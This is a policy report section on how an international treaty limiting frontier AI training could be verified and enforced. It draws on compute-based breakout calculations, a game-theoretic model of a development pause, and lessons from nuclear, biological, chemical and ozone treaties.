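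Auditors could work full time inside companies such as OpenAI, much as American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The auditors could review research plans before work began. AI tools could also read a company's code and flag forbidden experiments, but nobody yet knows how to make such a review reliable enough to trust. These checks would expose almost everything a company was working on. Scher suggests that automated reviewers might report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see the rest.

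AI systems may be doing most AI research by the time governments agree to restrict that research. Software is easy to copy and harder to find than a group of scientists, but constantly monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring a person.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Governments could set up whistleblower programmes soonest, since these need no new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers people who report fraud 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher thinks an AI agreement should offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowers could report privately to inspectors and disclose only violations, which would limit the loss of trade secrets.

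Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials and look for inconsistencies. The interviewees' government might send an observer to prevent misconduct, but few people would admit to a secret project in front of that observer. Better lie detectors would help, but scientists have not established that existing ones are reliable, and governments could easily abuse them. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of both interviews and whistleblowing unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

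Intelligence agencies can already look for secret projects without anyone's consent by following money, intercepting communications and recruiting informants. Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes because chips and data centres are its only conspicuous physical parts. The inspected country also cannot control which secrets foreign spies take. A government that relies on spies may be unable to prove an accusation without exposing its sources, so other members of the agreement might not believe it.

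### How long inspectors would have

Breakout is a move, secret or open, to exceed the limits of an agreement. Suppose that a country uses 25,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. In practice it gets 40% of that speed:

25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁹ operations a second.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Inspectors have that long to discover the run, agree on what they have found and persuade their governments to act. If the country has twice as many chips, or needs half as many operations, inspectors have about 58 days.

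The same calculation shows how much the choice of limit affects verification:

| Chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 25,000 | 116 days | 28 hours |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days |

Satellite imagery could help verify a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A cluster small enough to escape satellite detection would need most of a year to complete such a run, which gives whistleblowers and spies time to find it. The 10²⁴ limit in the MIRI draft would be harder to verify, because a cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month and satellites would probably miss the building.

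The MIRI draft would control the chips themselves, giving countries 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, even at the faster speed that less precise arithmetic allows. But Scher and colleagues concede that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. The limit would therefore depend on each government searching honestly within its own borders, using sales records and the police.

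### A pause that gets harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that a pause also becomes harder to verify as it goes on. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree that for 36 months they will stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. They also keep acquiring chips during the pause, and total computing power doubles every six months.

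The follower might cheat by continuing its work in secret. If it started at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. That is longer than its six-month lag because it normally learns a lot from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If it first complied for a year, the gap would be the same, but it would have far more computing power and would catch up in 8.6 months. After two years of compliance, it would need 5.7 months.

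If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development and both countries race. Gan gives each country these payoffs:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances.

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, unless monitoring changes the calculation. Suppose that monitoring would discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and that the leader has w months to discover it. Cheating then goes unnoticed with probability e^(−mw). The follower will comply if

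3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which means that mw must be at least 0.383.

Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause compared with a race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Putting the two conditions together, w must be at least

0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months.

The time the follower needs to catch up falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9. Until then, cooperation is possible, though both countries racing is also a stable outcome. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to either country.

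### How far the date depends on the assumptions

Gan does not present month 18.9 as a forecast, and the date moves a great deal when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
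| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never possible |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

The cost of monitoring matters most for policy, because research can lower it. But the figure of 27 and the payoffs are invented. The model also counts only the resources spent on monitoring. If inspections exposed military or commercial secrets, governments would weigh that too, and the date would come sooner.

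The example also assumes that the follower is weak. It gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, and its own research is worth only what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese models were several months or more behind and that a shortage of computing power held Chinese laboratories back. This testimony supports the six-month lag but not such extreme dependence. In Epoch AI's count, China has at least 5.5% of the world's frontier AI chips, though chips differ in power. If China can do more on its own than the model assumes, there is less time for verification.

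Other assumptions may exaggerate the danger. In the model, the follower wins something decisive as soon as it passes the leader's frozen level. Yet in Gan's own example, even if the follower cheated from the beginning and the leader waited the full 36 months before restarting, the leader would still be first to reach the final milestone, an AI better than the best human scientists in every field. Cheating would benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it for an attack.

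The model's risks are also milder than those in Gan's starting scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower win than restart the race, so its threat to restart the race is not credible and monitoring cannot deter anyone. Six months of safety research lowers the risk enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

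Finally, deterrence in this model is much weaker than readers might expect. At the start of the pause, the cheapest adequate monitoring would catch only 32% of cheats in time. That would deter a government that weighs its expected gains as Gan assumes, but not one that is reckless or thinks it can hide unusually well. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, cheating would still succeed about half the time. Anyone who believes a single success could be catastrophic would want far more inspection than the countries in this model are willing to buy.

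The time to respond shrinks if computing power keeps growing during a pause, and this result is more reliable than the date. An agreement could slow the decline by limiting chip production, which the MIRI draft would allow its council to do. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop falling if computing power stopped growing. Negotiators should therefore consider limiting new chips as part of any long pause, even though this would also deprive people of cheaper AI for harmless purposes.

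### Objections and replies

Better algorithms would weaken a treaty's compute limits just as they weaken the legal thresholds. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, the 116-day run above would take 39 days after one year and 13 after two. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have produced roughly two years' worth of improvement on its own. Governments can lower the limits and restrict research, but research is the hardest thing to verify. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent violations indefinitely. They think verification should give countries time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before the technology spreads, which is a more realistic aim than a permanent ban.

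Small clusters raise a similar problem, because half of the important ideas in Scher's examples needed only a few chips. The reply is that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project will eventually need more computing power and become easier to find. A ban would also drive away investors and most law-abiding researchers. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

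Verification could also concentrate power. The MIRI draft gives two governments a veto over everyone's largest AI projects, has them track researchers, and allows for chips that officials can disable remotely. Scher and colleagues answer that, without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Baker and colleagues offer more practical protection. They would limit checks to the largest uses of computing power and require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

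NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, objects that a treaty would burden the United States more than China. It argues that American companies would obey because courts would enforce the treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It also argues that a slowdown would favour China, which is behind. The second argument depends on the first, because a pause would preserve the American lead if both sides complied. The prospect of cheating is a reason to insist on verification, but China's political system would make some checks less effective there. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project would probably take a greater risk than an American one, and foreign inspectors would have fewer journalists and courts to help them.

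NIPP also argues that governments cannot count and cap AI as they do missiles, because it is a general-purpose technology. The drafts partly address this by counting chips. But the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a forbidden model, so inspectors also have to know what the chips in each data centre are being used for. The technical checks for this are the least mature.

Countries without frontier developers would also give up the chance to build such models. Scholefield and colleagues suggest offering them a share of AI's benefits, or restricting trade in AI products with countries that stay outside the agreement.

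A violation must also have consequences. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, cyberattacks and military strikes among the possible responses. Sanctions are safest but usually take months to have an effect, by which time a violator with 25,000 chips could have finished its training run. Attacks work faster but could start a war over a mistaken finding. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest intermediate steps when the evidence is ambiguous, such as closer inspection or a temporary halt at the suspected data centre.

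## The record of arms control and environmental treaties

No treaty limits frontier AI, so the best evidence on whether one could work comes from agreements on other dangerous technologies. Their record is mixed, though supporters of an AI treaty often present them as successes. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023), for example, recommends copying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Yet the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme just as it joined the convention that banned such weapons.

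### The evidence on treaties in general

In 2022 the journal PNAS published the first systematic review of what treaties achieve. Poirier and Hoffman, who co-wrote the review, report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended results. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Poirier told the science magazine Nautilus that only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine, and that these covered 53 treaties.

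The studies measured very different things, from child labour to pollution, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect / standard error.

Z is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. If a study estimates that a treaty cut pollution by 10%, Z is 2.5 with a standard error of 4 points and 1 with a standard error of 10 points. A low score can therefore mean that a treaty did little or that the data were poor, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have studied many treaties too little to tell which.

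Only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. For instance, child labour increased after countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

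Outside trade and finance, the only design feature linked to a treaty's success was enforcement, the power of a court, committee or other authority to impose a specific penalty. Oversight and transparency were not linked to success, which may count against AI proposals that rely on disclosure and inspection. However, Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that only two of the five environmental treaties in the analysis had enforcement mechanisms, and that none of the 28 treaties on security, human rights, humanitarian and maritime matters did. The finding therefore rests on very few treaties, none of them about weapons. "Oversight" also includes committees that only read governments' own reports, a much weaker check than having inspectors measure uranium.

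Treaties negotiated by fewer countries did better, especially those negotiated by about five or fewer. This is mildly encouraging for an agreement that starts with the United States and China, though small groups may succeed because their members already agree. The review excluded treaties between only two countries, so its findings don't cover American–Soviet arms control, the closest precedent.

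Disasters that did not happen are also hard to capture in an average. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The NPT may deserve some of the credit, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Individual cases are better evidence of how governments cheat and how others detect it.

### Nuclear safeguards and Iraq

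The NPT, which took effect in 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire them and agree to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they can share in civilian nuclear technology. The checks, called safeguards, work like an audit. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure only 104 kg, they have to find out whether the difference comes from measurement error or theft.

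This method can show that a declaration is correct but not that it is complete. The accounts of every declared plant can balance while a secret plant uses uranium that was never recorded. As the IAEA (2003) explains, inspectors used to assume tacitly that a country's first declaration was complete.

Iraq took advantage of this. It had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. But they saw not much more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). The Washington Institute quotes Dimitri Perricos, who led the first inspection team after the 1991 Gulf War, as saying that Iraq had done most of its secret development work in a part of Tuwaitha where inspectors had never been.

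The UN Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers in Iraq just after the country lost the 1991 Gulf War. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the first team noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for one. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs just after the team had left. When inspectors tracked the equipment to a military camp, guards kept them out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. They arrived at the next camp without warning. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy of nearly a hundred vehicles leaving by the back, carrying magnets for enriching uranium.

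Faced with this evidence, Iraq declared its enrichment programme and almost 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. It still hid other work, including details of the bomb's explosive package, until a senior general left the country in August 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The inspections succeeded, but under conditions that no great power would accept. By December 1998 inspectors saw no sign that Iraq could still make a significant amount of weapons material, according to a document published by the Acronym Institute.

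The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that adopt it report on their whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste, and give inspectors short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can also take environmental samples elsewhere. But the protocol is voluntary, as Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes. The IAEA draws no formal conclusion about whether a country's declaration is complete if that country has not adopted the protocol.

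Even inspectors with strong legal powers depend on the cooperation of the country they inspect. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. Its officials gave inspectors records and access beyond what the law required, and the IAEA eventually accepted its declaration. North Korea also cooperated at first, but became less cooperative once the inspectors' measurements did not match its declaration.

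### Biological weapons and the Soviet Union

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons. Britain's draft had included on-site inspections and a ban on research. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text.

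At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. This capacity made the Soviet Union dangerous even without a large stockpile, so counting weapons would have missed much of the threat.

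Part of the pressure to expand the Soviet biological weapons programme came from scientists. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and that biologists promoted genetic engineering to the military to bring it into the country at all. American intelligence may have added to the pressure by feeding Moscow false information until 1971 that the United States still had a secret programme, though Leitenberg doubts that this affected the Soviet decision.

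In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident 13 years later, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Foreign governments had suspected the truth but could not establish it without a right to inspect.

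The breakthrough came in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to close the programme. Leitenberg writes that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and denied it, and that his military officials habitually lied to him. Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised access to the military laboratories, but talks on access collapsed in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

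The Soviet Union and then Russia had thus violated the convention for at least 17 years, and even a full admission of guilt did not lead to full inspections. *Nuclear blindness* lists questions that were still unanswered years later, including what had happened to the seed cultures that the plants could have used to grow new weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention, partly because it doubted that they would catch violators and feared that they would expose its companies' secrets.

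### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, was designed to avoid these weaknesses. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors also visit civilian factories that handle listed chemicals, since a plant that makes pesticides may be able to make nerve agents. Companies can cover equipment or restrict access to protect trade secrets if they satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

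In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons stockpiles, which had totalled more than 72,000 tonnes. Few disarmament agreements have achieved as much, but that total covers only what states declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin again in 2017. The evidence came from victims, witnesses and samples after people had died.

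The consequences for Syria were weak. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW, and the OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member used this power in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand in return.

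### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Within a decade, CFC production and consumption had fallen by more than 80%, according to Dugoua (2021). Poorer countries had longer to comply, and a fund helped pay for their new equipment.

The protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and threatened to ban imports of products made with them. This pressure grows as more countries join, so it can make a treaty hard to stay out of even if few countries want to join first. Suppose that staying out saves a country $5 million a year but costs it $20 million multiplied by the members' share of world trade. Once members account for more than a quarter of world trade, the country does better by joining.

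Enforcement did not prevent all cheating. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had agreed to end its production by 2010. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China had reported no such production. Its government inspected factories and punished offenders, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

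The CFC-11 case is the most encouraging of the four because outsiders detected the violation without entering China and the government acted. The damage can also be partly repaired. *A Method for Calculating Offsets to Ozone Depletion and Climate Impacts* (Dreyfus, Montzka and colleagues, 2023) describes how to calculate what would compensate for such emissions.

### Leaving a treaty

A country can also escape a treaty's limits legally, by withdrawing:

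| | Notice | Must the country cite extraordinary events? | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NPT** | 3 months | Yes | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) |
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty** | 6 months | Yes | United States, 2002 |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | 3 months | Yes | Nobody |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | 90 days | Yes | Nobody |
| **Montreal Protocol** | 1 year, after the first four years | No | Nobody |
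| **Paris Agreement on climate change** | 1 year, after the first three years | No | United States, 2020 and 2026 |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles so that neither side could strike first and expect to survive retaliation. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty, arguing that it prevented the country from developing defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Russian cheating was not the reason for the withdrawal. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, a separate treaty on reducing nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could break down in the same way if one member came to fear a country outside it.

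North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, after the dispute over its declaration, but suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect. In 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, arguing that it had only one day of notice left. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, although many countries have never recognised the withdrawal.

Iran may be the next country to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement (Iran International, *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*). Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites. Inspectors aim to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by the end of July their check of Iran's stock was overdue (IAEA, 2026). Iranian lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September 2026 (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push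 for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). In late November the head of parliament's national security committee said it would act quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Fars*, 2026).

The dispute has also hurt the treaty as a whole. Its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded sites. Governments that are considering inspections of their data centres will notice that inspections did not protect Iran's sites from attack.

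Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys eight treaty regimes and observes that none specifies what conditions would make its limits unnecessary. The treaties mainly set rules for members who want to leave early. Leaving out those conditions would be a serious gap in an AI agreement, because many governments would accept limits only until someone had made the technology safe.

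Finke proposes an agreement that caps training compute for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke models the proposal on the ozone regime, in which a 1985 convention promised research and the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. Finke would impose the limits first because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

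Good conditions for lifting the cap are hard to write. Members could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause one on purpose. They could also require safeguards that withstand attack, but testing may not show whether safeguards meet that condition. Finke describes a system that no one defeated on every test request in about 3,000 hours of testing. Several people did so within five days after its developer opened the challenge to the public.

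The proposal also favours members that want to race. If extending the agreement requires everyone's consent, one country can end it by refusing. The NPT had a better rule, under which a majority of members could extend it after 25 years, and in 1995 they made it permanent. The United States and China would probably not accept being outvoted on AI, though Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members might be enough.

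Members could leave Finke's agreement early with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The other members could therefore build more capacity before the departing country was free to use its own. But 25,000 chips could also complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in roughly four months, as calculated in the last section. A country that secretly started such a run on the day it gave notice could finish before its withdrawal took effect. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI.

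### How far the comparisons apply to AI

The main violations in Iraq, the Soviet Union, Syria and China came to light through photographs, defectors, victims and air samples, not through routine inspections of declared sites. The exception was North Korea, where inspectors' own measurements exposed the problem. An AI agreement would therefore need intelligence gathering and whistleblower protection as well as chip registers and inspectors.

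Some features of AI make it easier to control than the technologies in these cases, and others make it harder:

| | Visible materials | Easy to copy? | Who develops it | Substitutes for civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | Uranium and large plants | No | Governments | Not needed, since reactors stay legal |
| **Biological weapons** | Few | Yes, from a small culture | Governments | Not needed, since medicine stays legal |
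| **Chemical weapons** | Listed chemicals | No | Governments, with ingredients from industry | Not needed for most industry |
| **CFCs** | Gas in the atmosphere | No | Companies | Other chemicals |
| **Frontier AI** | Chips and data centres | Yes, once trained | Mostly companies | Smaller or specialised models, in part |

The comparison with nuclear weapons is most accurate before a model is trained. Chips, like uranium, come from a limited supply chain, and a large data centre's electricity use can reveal it, as happened with Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya. A trained model is more like a seed culture for a biological weapon, which is easy to hide and regrow. Iraq could not easily rebuild its enrichment plants after inspectors destroyed them, but a government that claimed to have deleted a forbidden model could keep a copy on a few hard drives. Disarmament would be almost impossible to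 verify, so an agreement has to concentrate on preventing the training run.

Private AI developers might also break rules their governments have accepted, as the Chinese factories that made CFC-11 did. The OPCW's inspections of chemical plants are the most useful precedent, because they show that companies can admit foreign inspectors and still keep secrets. But OPCW inspectors have a list of chemicals to look for, and nobody has an equally reliable test for a dangerous AI model.

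The comparison between AI and weapons is weakest on civilian value. A country that gives up biological weapons can still develop vaccines, whereas the same frontier model might design a vaccine and help attack a power grid. CFCs are a closer comparison because they had civilian uses and companies had to replace them. Dugoua found that the Montreal Protocol itself encouraged research on substitutes, so negotiators should not assume that today's alternatives are the only ones. Limits on frontier training might similarly push developers towards specialised models or safer designs. These could replace much of the commercial benefit, but a government that wants military superiority over a rival will not accept a weaker model.

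The trade pressure that made the Montreal Protocol attractive would also work unevenly in an AI agreement. The United States and China could use access to chips and AI services to bring smaller countries in, but neither depends on the other members enough for the threat of losing trade to keep it from leaving.

Speed may be the most serious difference. About five years passed between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and its public discovery, and the ozone layer could tolerate the delay. If the complexity of the tasks AI can handle kept doubling every four to seven months, as the UN's scientific panel estimates, it would grow by a factor of at least

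2^(60/7) ≈ 380

in the same five years. Such a trend may not last, but even a fraction of that growth would give a violator a lead that no later inspection could undo.
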